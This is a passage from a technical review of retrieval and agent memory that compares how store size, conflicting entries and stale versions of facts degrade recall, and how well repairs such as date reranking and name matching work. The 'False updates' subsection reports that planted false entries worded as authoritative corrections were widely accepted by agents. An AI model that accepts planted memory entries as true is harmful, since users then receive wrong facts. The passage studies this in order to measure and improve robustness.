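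Weller and colleagues also built a dataset called LIMIT to test real models. Each document lists things that one invented person likes. Each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes a certain thing, and the answer is always two people. The answers cover nearly every possible pair from the same group of 46 people. The small version contains only those people's 46 documents, and the full version has 50,000.

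| Search method | Recall@2, 46 documents | Recall@2, 50,000 documents | Recall@100, 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever (one vector per document) | 54.3% | 3.0% | 18.9% |
| Gemini Embedding (one vector per document) | 33.7% | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 Embedding (one vector per document) | 19.0% | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (many vectors per document) | 83.5% | 23.1% | 54.8% |
| BM25 | 97.8% | 85.7% | 93.6% |

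The theorem doesn't explain these failures either, because vectors with only 12 dimensions can solve the small version, yet models with over 3,000 dimensions fail on it. One model reached a recall@2 of 96.5% when trained on the test questions themselves, but never exceeded 1.1% when trained on similar questions about other things. Its vectors had enough dimensions to represent the right answers, but the model hadn't learned a general way to use them.

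The two recall@2 columns show crowding directly, because the 1,000 questions have the same answers in both versions and the added people don't like the thing in question. Their documents still resemble the right ones, since they are also lists of likes, and Promptriever's recall fell from 54.3% to 3.0%. BM25 lost far less because it can match the exact word, but this advantage disappears when the wording differs. Replacing the things in the small version's documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", cut BM25's score by more than 89% and Qwen3 Embedding's by 38.9%. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when it received the 46 documents at once, so the difficulty wasn't in reading them.

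### Experiments that enlarge the collection

LIMIT is deliberately difficult. Studies of retrieval-augmented generation on more ordinary questions find smaller losses, and sometimes none.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *M-RAG*, kept the document that answers each question and added other documents around it, from none up to the whole collection. They graded answers to questions about stories with F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. With a standard search over passages of fixed length, F1 fell 45%, from 0.131 to 0.072. With their own index, it fell 11%, from 0.151 to 0.134. For each piece of evidence, this index stores a short description of about 20 tokens for the search to match and a longer text for the reader. The embedding of a passage that covers several topics blends them, whereas the embedding of a short description can lie close to that of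 the question it answers. In the calculation above, better descriptions lower p. But both scores are low even with a single document, so much of the difficulty comes from something other than the search.

The decline can also be gradual. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) compared four complete systems as a collection grew from about 5,000 to 200,000 documents. Retrieval was scored with NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. The two simpler systems' scores fell linearly with the logarithm of the collection's size, as expected if p varies widely between queries. The system that used MiniLM without lexical search declined fastest. Scores stayed roughly flat for the two heavier systems, which split documents hierarchically and merge related pieces after the search.

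A developer who tested only on a small collection would have chosen the wrong system for a large one. One of the two simpler systems led at 5,000 and 15,000 documents, but one of the two heavier systems had overtaken it by 25,000 and was 13.7% ahead at 200,000. The differences at some intermediate sizes could be chance, since the study used at most 93 retrieval questions. The gains from separate search improvements also may not add up. Three techniques together raised the retrieval score by 17%, compared with the 47% expected from their separate effects.

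Levy and colleagues found no comparable decline in faithfulness, which measures whether the retrieved text supports the answer. This doesn't show that the answers stayed correct, because an answer can be faithful to the wrong document. If Dana's assistant retrieves only the entry about Northgate Bank and names the bank as the employer, the answer still counts as faithful.

How much a larger collection hurts retrieval depends on the search method. *Does Generative Retrieval Overcome the Limitations of Dense Retrieval?* (2025) compares dense retrieval with models that generate the identifier of the right document, and finds that dense retrieval's performance drops more as the collection grows. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) uses 28 nested collections of business documents, ranging from 1,144 to about 500,000 documents, with the same questions, relevant documents and deliberately misleading documents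 in each. It finds that BM25, a keyword search method, performs best at scale.

Graph indexes, which link related facts or passages, do not reliably solve this problem. In *The Price of Meaning*, the graph memory forgot about as fast as the vector search. Levy and colleagues dropped 63 planned graph configurations after a trial in which the graph roughly doubled response time without measurably improving retrieval. *When to Use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier comparison in which a graph system was 13.4% less accurate than ordinary retrieval on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. It also cites a 4.5% gain in reasoning depth on questions that require several linked facts.

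An agent that can search repeatedly seems to lose less accuracy as the collection grows. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) describes an agent that ranks documents by embedding similarity, searches them for exact words in that order, and reranks the matches before reading them. With GPT-5.4 mini as the model, its accuracy on 100 difficult questions fell from 84% to 79% when the collection grew from 100,000 documents to a million. Another agent, which used BM25 to choose which documents to explore, fell from 78% to 69%. Each percentage point is one question, so the difference between the two declines could be chance, but both declines are much smaller than the simple calculation would suggest. One likely reason is that each new wording of a query ranks the documents differently, which gives the agent another chance to find the target. Ranking still matters for agents that work with files. The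 same paper cites evidence that agents searching raw files without any ranking become less accurate as the collection grows, and that the number of tool calls they need rises rapidly.

Repeating the same question is less useful than rewording it. Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, sampled five answers to each question and found that in 59% of the errors with dense retrieval, all five agreed. The model had usually received the same passages each time, so the agreement did not show that the passages were the right ones. In one example from a system with a graph index, all five answers to a question about an Egyptian temple gave Ramesses II, the pharaoh of the neighbouring temple, instead of Seti I. The 59% is an upper limit on the share of errors caused by repeatedly retrieving the wrong passages, because a model can also be consistently wrong after good retrieval.

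Larger collections can even improve the answers. In *Less LLM, More Documents*, Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) enlarged a collection of web pages from 22 million to 264 million. F1 on Natural Questions rose from 44.3 to 50.4 (out of 100) with their largest reader, which has 14 billion parameters, and from 25.4 to 35.6 with the smallest, which has 0.6 billion. Most of the gain came from the first few enlargements. Scores rose because the new pages included more statements of the same facts, so the top passages contained the answer more often. The readers didn't become better at using the passages they received.

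The studies that found losses added only documents that don't answer the question, so the additions couldn't give the search more chances to find an answer. In an agent's memory store, new entries may or may not contain the answer. If the agent has recorded Dana's move to Helios Energy only once, new entries just compete with that record for a place in the top k results. But if a coding agent has logged the right test command after each of fifty tasks, the search needs to return only one of those fifty entries in the top k.

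## Is the size of the store to blame, or what is in it?

In the calculation above, the damage depends on N × p, where N is the number of new entries and p is the chance that each one outranks the entry the agent needs. The size of a store determines N and its content determines p, so a thousand entries that almost never outrank the needed one can do less harm than eight that usually do. To find out whether size or content matters more in practice, researchers have to change one and hold the other fixed.

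### Eight entries against 132

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with 50 travel-planning cases in *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*. In each case, a traveller has changed a choice, such as a budget or room type, and the store holds both the old and new values. The agent retrieves three entries and should answer with the new value. Plasticity, the paper's term for the uptake of valid updates, is the share of cases in which the agent does so.

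In the first test, added noise enlarged the stores from 3 entries to 135. Uptake, averaged over lexical and dense retrieval, fell from 0.510 to 0.455, with a low of 0.40 at 48 entries. The net loss came entirely from dense retrieval, where uptake fell from 0.50 to 0.38. With lexical retrieval, it ended at 0.53, slightly above where it began. The dense decline is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for its first and last values overlap.

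Next they fixed the number of new entries and varied their kind. The table gives uptake after eight new entries, with invented examples for the question "Where does Dana work now?"

| Kind of entry added | Example | Uptake, lexical | Uptake, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Neutral: similar form and length, no bearing on the answer | Dana joined a choir in February. | 0.84 | 0.80 |
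| Unrelated: about someone or something else | The car needs a service in May. | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Repeated: the old value again | Dana is on the credit team at Northgate Bank. | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Conflicting: another value for the same thing | Dana works for Alder Insurance. | 0.34 | 0.40 |

Eight conflicting entries cut uptake by 0.50 under lexical retrieval and 0.44 under dense retrieval, whereas 132 noise entries had cut it by 0.055. The two tests started from different levels of uptake, so the ratio between these losses is only rough. Comparisons within the table are firmer, and they show that conflicting entries cut uptake by 0.48 more than the same number of unrelated ones under lexical retrieval (95% interval 0.34 to 0.62) and by 0.26 more under dense retrieval (0.12 to 0.40).

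Eight unrelated entries also lowered recall@3, by 0.06 to 0.32 across four embedding models, compared with 0.42 to 0.58 for eight conflicting entries. For the model most sensitive to unrelated entries, they caused a drop more than half as large as conflicting entries did.

The effect of content is also exaggerated because the agent reads only three entries. Under lexical retrieval, two repeats of the old value lowered uptake to 0.50, and six more made no difference. Two repeats and the original old entry are enough to fill all three places. An agent that read ten entries could take in the right one along with nine competing entries, and its reader would then have to choose among them.

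The extra entries did not help the agent on a mirrored test, where the newest entry describes a one-off exception and the question asks about the traveller's standing preference. Repeats left its score at 0.92, and eight conflicting entries lowered it to 0.54 under dense retrieval. If the extra entries had simply made the agent more conservative, its score should have risen.

### Failing to find an entry and failing to use it

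Ding and colleagues split uptake into two factors:

P(correct) = P(retrieved) × P(correct | retrieved)

The first factor is recall@3 for the new value, and the second is how often the reader answers correctly once the search has found it. The split is exact because the scoring counts an answer as wrong whenever the search missed the new value, even if the reader guessed it correctly.

| Eight entries added | Lexical: retrieved | Lexical: correct if retrieved | Dense: retrieved | Dense: correct if retrieved |
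|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Unrelated | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Repeated | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Conflicting | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

With conflicting entries, lexical search found the new value in only 17 of the 50 cases (34%), but the reader answered all 17 correctly. If the store holds the new value, one old value and eight conflicting ones, picking three of the ten at random would find the new value 30% of the time, so lexical search barely distinguished it from the others. Dense search did better than chance, but the reader then got a quarter of the cases wrong even when the right entry had been retrieved.

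Some of the reader's errors have little to do with competition from the added entries. When the added entries were neutral, lexical search retrieved the new value every time, but the reader still got 16% of the cases wrong.

Since lexical and dense search fail in different ways, Ding and colleagues trained a small classifier to choose how much weight to give each one, based on signals such as how similar the top candidates are and whether the two searches agree. When they added cases with conflicting entries to its training data, the agent's success on new cases of that kind rose from 0.386 to 0.686 for travel planning, and by 0.114 to 0.614 on four other datasets. Success on other cases didn't fall. The classifier mainly helped by getting the right entry into the top three, and did much less to rank it above competing entries. It was also tied to one embedding model. With three others, it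 ranked entries slightly worse than a fixed mixture of the two searches until it was retrained.

### Why lexical search looks both immune and vulnerable

These results seem to contradict those of Barman and colleagues, who found no forgetting with BM25 search as competing entries were added. Ding and colleagues also used BM25, and BM25 with conflicting entries declined more than any other combination in their travel tests. It declined even more on the four other datasets, where they filled the stores with outdated values of the attribute being queried. In one case, the history names Leo Tolstoy as the user's favourite author, but the current favourite is Astrid Lindgren. As these stores grew to 135 entries from between two and four, uptake fell by 0.72 to 0.94 with BM25 but by only 0.04 to 0.12 with dense retrieval.

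The results probably differ because of whether the competitors share words with the query. Conflicting entries concern the same person and attribute as the question, so they tend to use its words. Unrelated entries concern other people or attributes and mostly don't. The travel experiment alone produced both results, with lexical recall@3 at 1.00 after eight unrelated additions and 0.34 after eight conflicting ones. Barman and colleagues attribute BM25's immunity to its matching keywords rather than meaning. That protects a search from competitors that resemble the query only in meaning, but not from ones that repeat its words.

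An assistant with one user will collect many entries of the second kind. Every note about Dana's employers is likely to contain "Dana" and some word for working, so BM25 has little basis for ranking the current one first.

The near-total failures on the four datasets may partly reflect details of the software. The classic BM25 formula gives a negative weight to any word that appears in more than half of the entries, such as "favourite" and "author" when nearly every entry concerns the user's favourite author. Programs correct for this in different ways, and Ding and colleagues note that their two versions of BM25 differ in this respect. Their program also breaks ties by arrival order, which could favour old values if it puts the earliest first. Dense search may have held up because an embedding can reflect that an entry describes a change, but in the travel cases it lost nearly as much as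 lexical search, so developers can't rely on this.

### False updates

An agent that accepts updates readily may also accept false ones. Ding and colleagues tested this by putting one false entry into stores of 24 and varying its wording. When the entry merely looked recent, the agent adopted the false value in 2% of cases under lexical retrieval and none under dense retrieval, the same rates as with ordinary noise. The rates rose to 23% and 12% when the entry was worded as a lasting update, and to 26% and 14% when it was worded as an authoritative correction. They conclude that false entries are accepted because their wording claims authority, rather than because they look recent.

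Their results on the other four datasets only partly agree. Each cell gives the acceptance rate under lexical and then dense retrieval.

| Dataset | One recent false entry | Three false entries repeating a value | One false entry labelled as an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERMA | 36% / 6% | 46% / 47% | 86% / 81% |
| LongMemEval | 44% / 21% | 52% / 85% | 49% / 75% |
| HorizonBench | 47% / 12% | 60% / 92% | 59% / 78% |
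| MEME | 43% / 6% | 48% / 37% | 93% / 77% |

Labeling the false entry an update raised acceptance above recency alone in all eight comparisons, which supports the finding about authority. The results contradict the claim that recency has a negligible effect, at least for lexical retrieval, where a single recent false entry was accepted more than a third of the time. In four of the eight comparisons, three entries repeating a false value were accepted more often than one labeled an update. Storing the same mistake three times could therefore mislead an agent about as badly as storing a false correction.

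No simple wording rule would fix this, because a sentence like "Dana has permanently moved to Helios Energy" reads the same whether it's true or false, and the agent should change its answer only if it's true. An agent that distrusted such sentences would accept fewer false updates but also do worse on valid ones.

### Can similarity between entries predict a collapse?

If competition between similar entries causes the failures, a developer might hope to see trouble coming by measuring how alike the entries are. Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *Attention Is Not Retention*, propose semantic density, written ρ, as a predictor of collapse in neural memories. It is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of embeddings:

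ρ = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

Their argument concerns a neural memory that adds every fact into one shared matrix. Each fact has a key k, which stands for what the fact is about, and a value v, which stands for its content. The matrix is M = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ. If all keys have length 1, looking up fact j gives

Mkⱼ = vⱼ + Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · kⱼ), summed over all i other than j

The first term is the right value. The rest is leakage from every other fact, weighted by how similar its key is to the right one. With five facts whose keys all have a similarity of 0.6, the four wrong values together weigh 2.4, against 1 for the right one. The leakage grows roughly as N × ρ, though Zahn and colleagues acknowledge that it may grow more slowly because wrong values can partly cancel. In their experiments, such memories collapsed with as few as five facts when ρ was above 0.6, and with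 about 20 to 75 facts at moderate density.

In a store of text entries, by contrast, the search scores each entry separately and returns whole entries rather than a blend of them, and Zahn and colleagues exempt discrete storage from their limit. As an average over all pairs, ρ is also a poor measure of what harms a particular query. Suppose a store has 1,000 entries with an average similarity of 0.3, and an agent adds eight that contradict the entry about Dana's employer. This creates 36 pairs of very similar entries, eight with the original and 28 among the new ones. If those pairs have a similarity of 0.9 and all other new pairs have 0.3, ρ rises by only about 0.00004, even though the query about Dana's employer may now fail.

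Two of the three authors later found in *Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) that density didn't matter for facts in a context window either. They had expected a decline, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly with anywhere from 10 to 7,000 drug facts in its context, and did equally well on 1,000 near-duplicates with pairwise similarities above 0.95. At 8,000 facts the prompt exceeded the model's limit and the request failed. GPT-4o's score dropped to zero at 3,000 facts. The small model that Barman and colleagues tested had collapsed at around 120 competing facts, so this sort of limit depends heavily on the model.

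Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026), in *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, tested ρ directly on text stores. They used 805 snapshots released by another team, covering 13 memory methods in six task settings. Each snapshot shows a store after the agent has worked through a given number of tasks. Where possible, they matched each snapshot with the agent's accuracy on a fixed set of other tasks. If ρ started rising after 150 tasks and accuracy started falling after 200, ρ would have a lead of 50 tasks and could have served as a warning.

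Before looking at how accuracy changed within each run, the authors defined a turn and chose ρ and 13 other statistics to test. The median lead of ρ was zero, and none of the other statistics gave a reliable lead after correction for the number of tests. The best of these was the average distance from an entry to its nearest neighbour, which shrank a median of 50 tasks before accuracy fell.

The paper also uses a looser definition, which measures the lead up to the first checkpoint after accuracy peaked and gives more runs to compare.

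| Measure | Runs compared | Median lead, in tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of entries | 49 | 50 |
| Number of tokens | 54 | 50 |
| Distance to nearest neighbour | 51 | 50 |
| Similarity of the closest 1% of pairs | 25 | 75 |
| ρ | 16 | 0 |

Under this definition, local crowding did change before accuracy peaked and fell, as expected if a few closely competing entries cause the decline. But the number of entries gave about as much advance notice, and a rising count is a weak warning because it occurs in any growing store, including one whose accuracy will never fall. Most of the evidence also comes from two benchmarks, AppWorld and WebShop, which supplied 45 of the 51 runs for nearest-neighbour distance.

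The study can't rule out that ρ gives some warning. Under the original definition, ρ and accuracy both had a detectable turn in only seven runs, and no statistic had more than 18 such runs. Samples this small could easily miss a real lead of moderate size. Still, the result puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes density as an alarm for text stores.

Density may still help if an agent measures it among the entries a search has just returned. On sets of nearly identical facts, Zahn and Chana found that embedding search ranked the right fact first only 20% of the time, no better than picking one at random. When they had the system switch to an exact lookup by subject and attribute whenever the average similarity among the retrieved facts exceeded 0.85, it found the right fact every time. This method requires a store with subject and attribute fields, and a developer would have to reset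 the threshold for other data.

### A collapse after 2,000 tasks

Gupta and colleagues also ran agents through 5,000 crafting tasks in a simulated world called PropWorld. After every 250 tasks, they tested the agents on the same 50 other tasks. One agent had no memory. Three had memories of limited size. The first of these kept only the latest 40 task records, the second kept a capped set of hints, and the third kept rewriting a short "cheatsheet". The last agent kept everything and put its whole store into every prompt instead of searching it.

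The only agent to collapse was the one that kept everything. With GPT-5.4 mini as the model, it solved between 4% and 8% of the test tasks at checkpoints up to task 2,000 and none from task 2,250 onward. Between those two checkpoints, its memory grew from 258,952 tokens to 291,064, passing the model's input limit of 272,000. Prompts over the limit were rejected, and each rejection was counted as a failure. A straight line through the first two measurements of the store's size would have predicted the overflow at about task 2,055, close to the actual crossing at around 2,100. In the run with a second model, Qwen3-32B, the agent's score also fell to zero and stayed there.

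The classifiers trained on the 805 snapshots were no use here. They raised false alarms in 56.9% of their decisions about the stable, size-limited stores and detected only 18% of the failures after success had dropped to zero.

The store's size clearly caused this collapse, but only by making the prompt too long. An agent that passes ten entries to its reader won't overflow the context window, however large its store becomes, unless the entries are huge. The size-limited agents stayed stable, but their stores had stopped growing, so their stability doesn't show that growth is harmless. An agent that solves only two to four of 50 tasks also has very little accuracy to lose, so a gradual decline would be hard to see. Each run used a single ordering of the tasks, and the paper acknowledges that gradual degradation can't be ruled out.

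### Facts that change and facts that don't

Zhu and colleagues separated size from content more cleanly by comparing different questions about the same store. They generated histories of 200 sessions and about 444,000 tokens each, in which some facts about the user change repeatedly and others never do. One agent keeps every exchange and searches the store by embedding, up to five times per question. The table shows this agent's accuracy at the end of the histories, with GPT-6 Luna as the reader, and the accuracy of the same model with the entire history in its context.

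| Versions of the changing fact | Current value, by search | Current value, full history | Number of versions so far, full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.06 |

Accuracy on facts that never changed stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 in all these conditions. The store was just as large for those questions, so its size can't explain the drop to 0.32, but the number of entries about the same fact can. Accuracy by search held for up to ten versions and fell sharply by twenty, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to versions outnumbering the results a search returns. The earlier calculation predicts this threshold when rivals fill the top k. The last column shows a different weakness, in that even a reader given every version failed to count them once there were many.

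Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MINTEVAL*, reach a similar conclusion with a benchmark of 15,600 questions about records that keep changing: simple stories about people and objects, chats with a user, revisions of Wikipedia articles and changes to software. The histories average 138,800 tokens and contain 86 updates each. Seven systems, some with trained memory managers, averaged 27.9% accuracy. They correctly answered 47.5% of questions about the latest value but only 21.0% of questions about an earlier value, such as the one from two edits ago. The first type of question tests for proactive interference and the second for retroactive interference.

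Questions about earlier values are hard even when length isn't a problem. The simple stories average only about 300 tokens, so any model can read them whole. Yet six of the systems scored between 16.1% and 44.9% on earlier values in these stories, compared with 57.4% to 85.7% on the latest ones. Part of the gap is probably due to the extra reasoning, since the model has to work out which moment the question refers to before it can look for the value.

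Lee and colleagues also checked where four of the systems failed on the Wikipedia questions. In 41.7% of cases, the necessary evidence was missing from what the system had retrieved or kept. In another 25.2%, the evidence was there but the answering model still got the question wrong, which leaves about a third correct. A better answering model therefore has a limited effect. Switching to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved results by 55.7% when the model read the full history, but by an average of only 1.7% when it worked from a memory system. Some of the 55.7% gain must come from Gemini's larger context limit, one million tokens instead of 65,000, because many of the histories didn't fit into the smaller one.

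One of their tests appears to favour size as the explanation. They inserted up to five irrelevant sentences between the facts of the simple stories, and accuracy fell. The agent that used embedding search suffered most, and sentences from novels hurt it more than sentences in the style of the stories. If similar entries were the main danger, the sentences in the style of the stories would probably have hurt it more. But to keep the right answers the same, they had removed any inserted sentence that shared both its subject and its object with a fact in the story, which also removed some of the strongest competitors. The test does support Ding and colleagues' finding that irrelevant entries can harm dense retrieval.

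In a working agent, the size of the store and the amount of conflicting content tend to increase together. Lee and colleagues found that when new information arrived, 76.8% of the operations performed by two trained memory managers added an entry, while the rest changed or deleted one. Many of the updates were small revisions of something already in the store, so an agent like this accumulates more entries about the same things over time.

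Rewriting memory to keep it small can also lose facts that are still true. Zhu and colleagues compared ten memory systems over 50 sessions, and none did best on every type of failure. With GPT-6 Luna, the agent that kept every exchange lost no facts from its store, but it answered 54% of questions about changed facts with an outdated value. Another agent merged older sessions into a summary and gave an outdated value only 4% of the time, but by the end its memory had lost 97% of the unchanging facts tested.

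### Confident wrong answers

A user may not notice any of this, because the agent keeps answering. In another test by Zhu and colleagues, the user states facts such as a library membership number during the first eight sessions and never changes them. Later sessions mention the same kinds of facts about other people, such as an uncle's membership number. The table shows accuracy on the user's own facts after session 8 and session 50, when the history is about 122,000 tokens long.

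| What the model answers from | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search over every exchange | 0.95 → 0.58 | 0.99 → 0.62 | 0.98 → 0.69 |
| A notebook that the model maintains | 0.48 → 0.19 | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.97 → 0.92 |
| The full history in context | 0.93 → 0.08 | 1.00 → 0.94 | 0.97 → 0.97 |

The two newer models lost almost no accuracy when they read the full history, so they could handle its length. With search they lost about a third of their accuracy, and GPT-6 Luna declined as much as the far weaker GPT-4o mini. A stronger model can't use an entry that the search never returns. But a stronger model helped greatly with the notebook, where the model decides what to write down and whose facts they are.

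As the searching agent's accuracy fell, it rarely admitted that it didn't know. In the runs with GPT-4o mini, it increasingly gave another person's value. Zhu and colleagues treat this pattern as indicative because the prompt allowed only a name or a number as an answer, which encouraged it. They saw something similar when they replaced the questions with tasks that depend on a remembered fact, such as drafting an email to the user's current nutritionist. Accuracy was lower from the earliest sessions because searches based on such requests are less specific. Most of the failed replies still looked complete. Some left out the value or used the wrong one, and others contained a placeholder. The agent asked the user in only a minority of cases.

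Identical wrong answers can also have different causes. In one history, the user's budget app, PennyTrack, works with ZephyrBank, while Alex's app, CoinWatch, works with StarlingBank. When Zhu and colleagues asked which bank the user's app works with, six of seven memory systems answered StarlingBank. Three of the six had stored the right information but did not retrieve everything needed to interpret it. One of these found the sentence "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without the earlier sentence that explains what "it" is. The other three had lost the information when they wrote or rewrote their memories. One had kept both banks' names but not the link between ZephyrBank and PennyTrack. Better search would repair only the first three systems, and you can't tell from the reply alone which repair a system needs. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend regularly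 asking an agent about things it should still know and checking its answers against a separate record.

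## Why do agents retrieve outdated facts, and what repairs it?

Older versions of a fact are among the most harmful competing entries. For example, the entry for Dana's old job at Northgate Bank may rank above the one for the new job at Helios Energy. A developer can reorder the search results, remove old versions from the store, or show the reader how old each entry is. These repairs depend mostly on whether the program can recognise two entries as versions of the same fact and whether the dates are reliable.

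### Why similarity can't tell old from new

Both entries about Dana's jobs match the question "Who is Dana's employer?" on the person and the relationship. They differ in the company's name, which the question doesn't mention.

Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, simulates this with entries whose embeddings point in the direction k + gv. Here k is a direction of length 1 that stands for the subject, v is another that stands for the value, and g sets how far the value moves the embedding. The query points along k alone. If v is at right angles to k, then

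cos(query, entry) = 1 / √(1 + g²)

With g = 0.4, every version scores 0.93, whatever its date. With real embeddings, the scores will differ slightly because one company's name will lie closer to the question than another's, but this closeness doesn't depend on which company is the current employer. With m versions in the store, the current one should therefore rank first on about one query in m.

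Murshed checked this on 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as an athlete's team or a politician's office. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database that records the years in which each value held, so no model had to judge which value was current. Murshed tuned the methods on 424 of the facts and tested them on the other 468. The program adds a sentence to the store for each value in chronological order, such as "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". The year goes into a separate field that the similarity search ignores. The test question is which team Sagan plays for now.

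Dense retrieval ranked a stale version first for 53.0% of the questions and the current version first for 46.4%. BM25 did worse, at 59.2% and 40.0%. The facts have 2.1 versions on average, so picking one at random would return the current version about 48% of the time (1 / 2.1), roughly as often as dense retrieval ranked it first. For facts with three or more versions, dense retrieval ranked the current one first only 28.9% of the time.

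StaleBench also measures contamination@5, the share of queries whose top five entries include both a current and a stale version of the fact. It was 97.4% with dense retrieval. A low figure can also mean that the top five often contained only the stale version, which counts as uncontaminated, so contamination@5 means little without the first-rank figure.

### Reordering and overwriting

The simplest repair is to rerank by date. The program takes the k most similar entries and moves the newest to the front. With k = 2, this doubled first-rank accuracy to 92.5%. Contamination@5 stayed at 97.4%, because the top five still held the same entries in a different order.

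Choosing k is hard because it must be large enough to include every version of the fact and small enough to exclude everything else. For "Where does Dana work?", the entries about home and cafés rank above both job entries. Raising k to 3 brings in the Helios entry, but if Dana mentioned the cafés in April, date reranking puts the newer café entry first. In StaleBench, date reranking succeeded on 96.7% of facts with two versions and 53.3% of those with more.

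Weighting by recency instead adds a bonus that shrinks with age:

score = similarity + λ × d^age

Suppose λ is 0.1, d is 0.9 and age is in months. If the Northgate entry is 12 months old, its score rises from 0.85 to 0.88, while the three-month-old Helios entry rises from 0.82 to 0.89 and ranks first. But every recent entry gets a bonus, including those about other subjects. In Murshed's test, first-rank accuracy reached 78.4%, with contamination@5 at 93.6%.

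Overwriting replaces the old version of a fact with the new one, so the program has to determine whether a new sentence describes a fact already in memory. One method replaces the nearest stored entry if its cosine similarity to the new one exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.60, this cut contamination@5 to 13.7%, but 73 of the 482 overwrites replaced an entry about a different fact, and 26 facts ended up with no entry.

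The program can also match entities by looking for a listed name in each new sentence and overwriting the entry filed under that name. It can also look for a name in the question and go straight to the newest entry under that name. The table compares these choices. "Perfect matching" is an ideal case in which the program is told which sentences describe the same fact but still searches by similarity.

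| Repair | Current version first | Contamination@5 | Entries kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense retrieval) | 46.4% | 97.4% | 995 |
| Rerank by date | 92.5% | 97.4% | 995 |
| Weight by recency | 78.4% | 93.6% | 995 |
| Overwrite by similarity threshold | 85.9% | 13.7% | 513 |
| Overwrite by exact name | 97.2% | 0.0% | 467 |
| Match names in questions only | 98.9% | 99.8% | 995 |
| Match names in both entries and questions | 98.9% | 0.0% | 464 |
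| Overwrite with perfect matching | 97.9% | 0.0% | 468 |

Name matching has an unusual advantage in this test because the 468 facts concern 467 subjects, so recognising the subject nearly always identifies the fact. An ordinary assistant has to match the attribute as well, because every entry in Dana's store mentions Dana, and a rule that overwrote by name alone would replace Dana's job with a note that Dana likes cafés.

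Overwriting also assumes that a fact has one value at a time. If Dana really had two jobs, an agent that stores only one employer would lose the other. On a larger set of 2,904 facts, most of which had several valid values in some year, even overwriting with perfect matching returned only 89.0% of the currently valid values in the top five, compared with 94.0% for a store that kept everything and weighted by recency.

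### When later entries use short names

People rarely repeat a full name. After introducing the Mexican politician Marcelo Ebrard, a writer may switch to "Ebrard" or "M. Ebrard". Murshed repeated the test with such short forms in 472 of the 995 sentences, but kept the full name in the first sentence about each fact and in all the questions. The approximate matching in the table below links names that share many three-letter sequences.

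| Repair | Current version first | Stale version first | Wrong fact first | Contamination@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense retrieval) | 11.1% | 86.8% | 2.1% | 88.2% |
| Rerank by date | 73.7% | 10.5% | 15.8% | 88.2% |
| Weight by recency | 41.9% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
| Overwrite by similarity threshold | 51.3% | 29.7% | 19.0% | 26.1% |
| Overwrite by exact name | 16.9% | 80.8% | 2.4% | 78.4% |
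| Overwrite by approximate name | 71.4% | 12.0% | 16.7% | 3.2% |
| Approximate names in questions only | 83.1% | 12.4% | 4.5% | 98.3% |
| Approximate names in both | 83.1% | 12.2% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| Overwrite with perfect matching | 82.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | 0.0% |

Exact matching fell from 97.2% to 16.9% because it no longer recognised most updates. It left 89.3% of facts split across several entries, and the stale entry usually contained the full name used in the question. Dense retrieval without repair dropped to 11.1% for the same reason.

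Matching names in entries removes old versions of a fact, while matching names in questions finds sentences such as "Ebrard now occupies the office", which an embedding search for the full name tends to miss. Even when names in entries were matched perfectly, an ordinary similarity search still missed 17.3% of facts. A program that already matches names when it writes entries can also match them when it searches, with almost no extra work.

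These figures still overstate how well name matching works. The questions never use a pronoun or a nickname, and the list contained only the subjects of the questions. When Murshed enlarged it to 2,995 names, approximate matching in both places went from equalling perfect matching to scoring 19.7 points below it. Matching three-letter sequences also can't link "VR46" to the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi. With real nicknames like that one, matching in both places reached 98.5% when the program had a complete table of them, but few developers will have such a table.

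Asking a language model to do the matching didn't solve the problem. GLM-4.6 was given each new sentence with the four most similar stored ones and had to pick out any that described the same fact. It scored 84.6% with full names, slightly less than the similarity threshold did, and 45.9% with short names. The right candidate was usually among the four, but the model often didn't merge it with the new sentence. The model had no list of names, so the comparison with name matching isn't equal.

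*Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) tests the harder case, in which one person has several changing attributes. Each memory entry gets a key that identifies a person and an attribute, such as Alex and the time of a daily meeting. With correct keys, none of 1,200 memory blocks prepared for the reader contained an outdated value, compared with 70.3% without keys.

They then introduced mistakes on purpose. When the program missed 20% of the updates, 37.0% of the blocks contained a stale value. When it filed 20% of them under the wrong key, 22.5% of the questions lost their current value. Using the wrong key is the worse mistake because it silently retires a fact that is still true, while a missed update leaves both versions visible to the reader.

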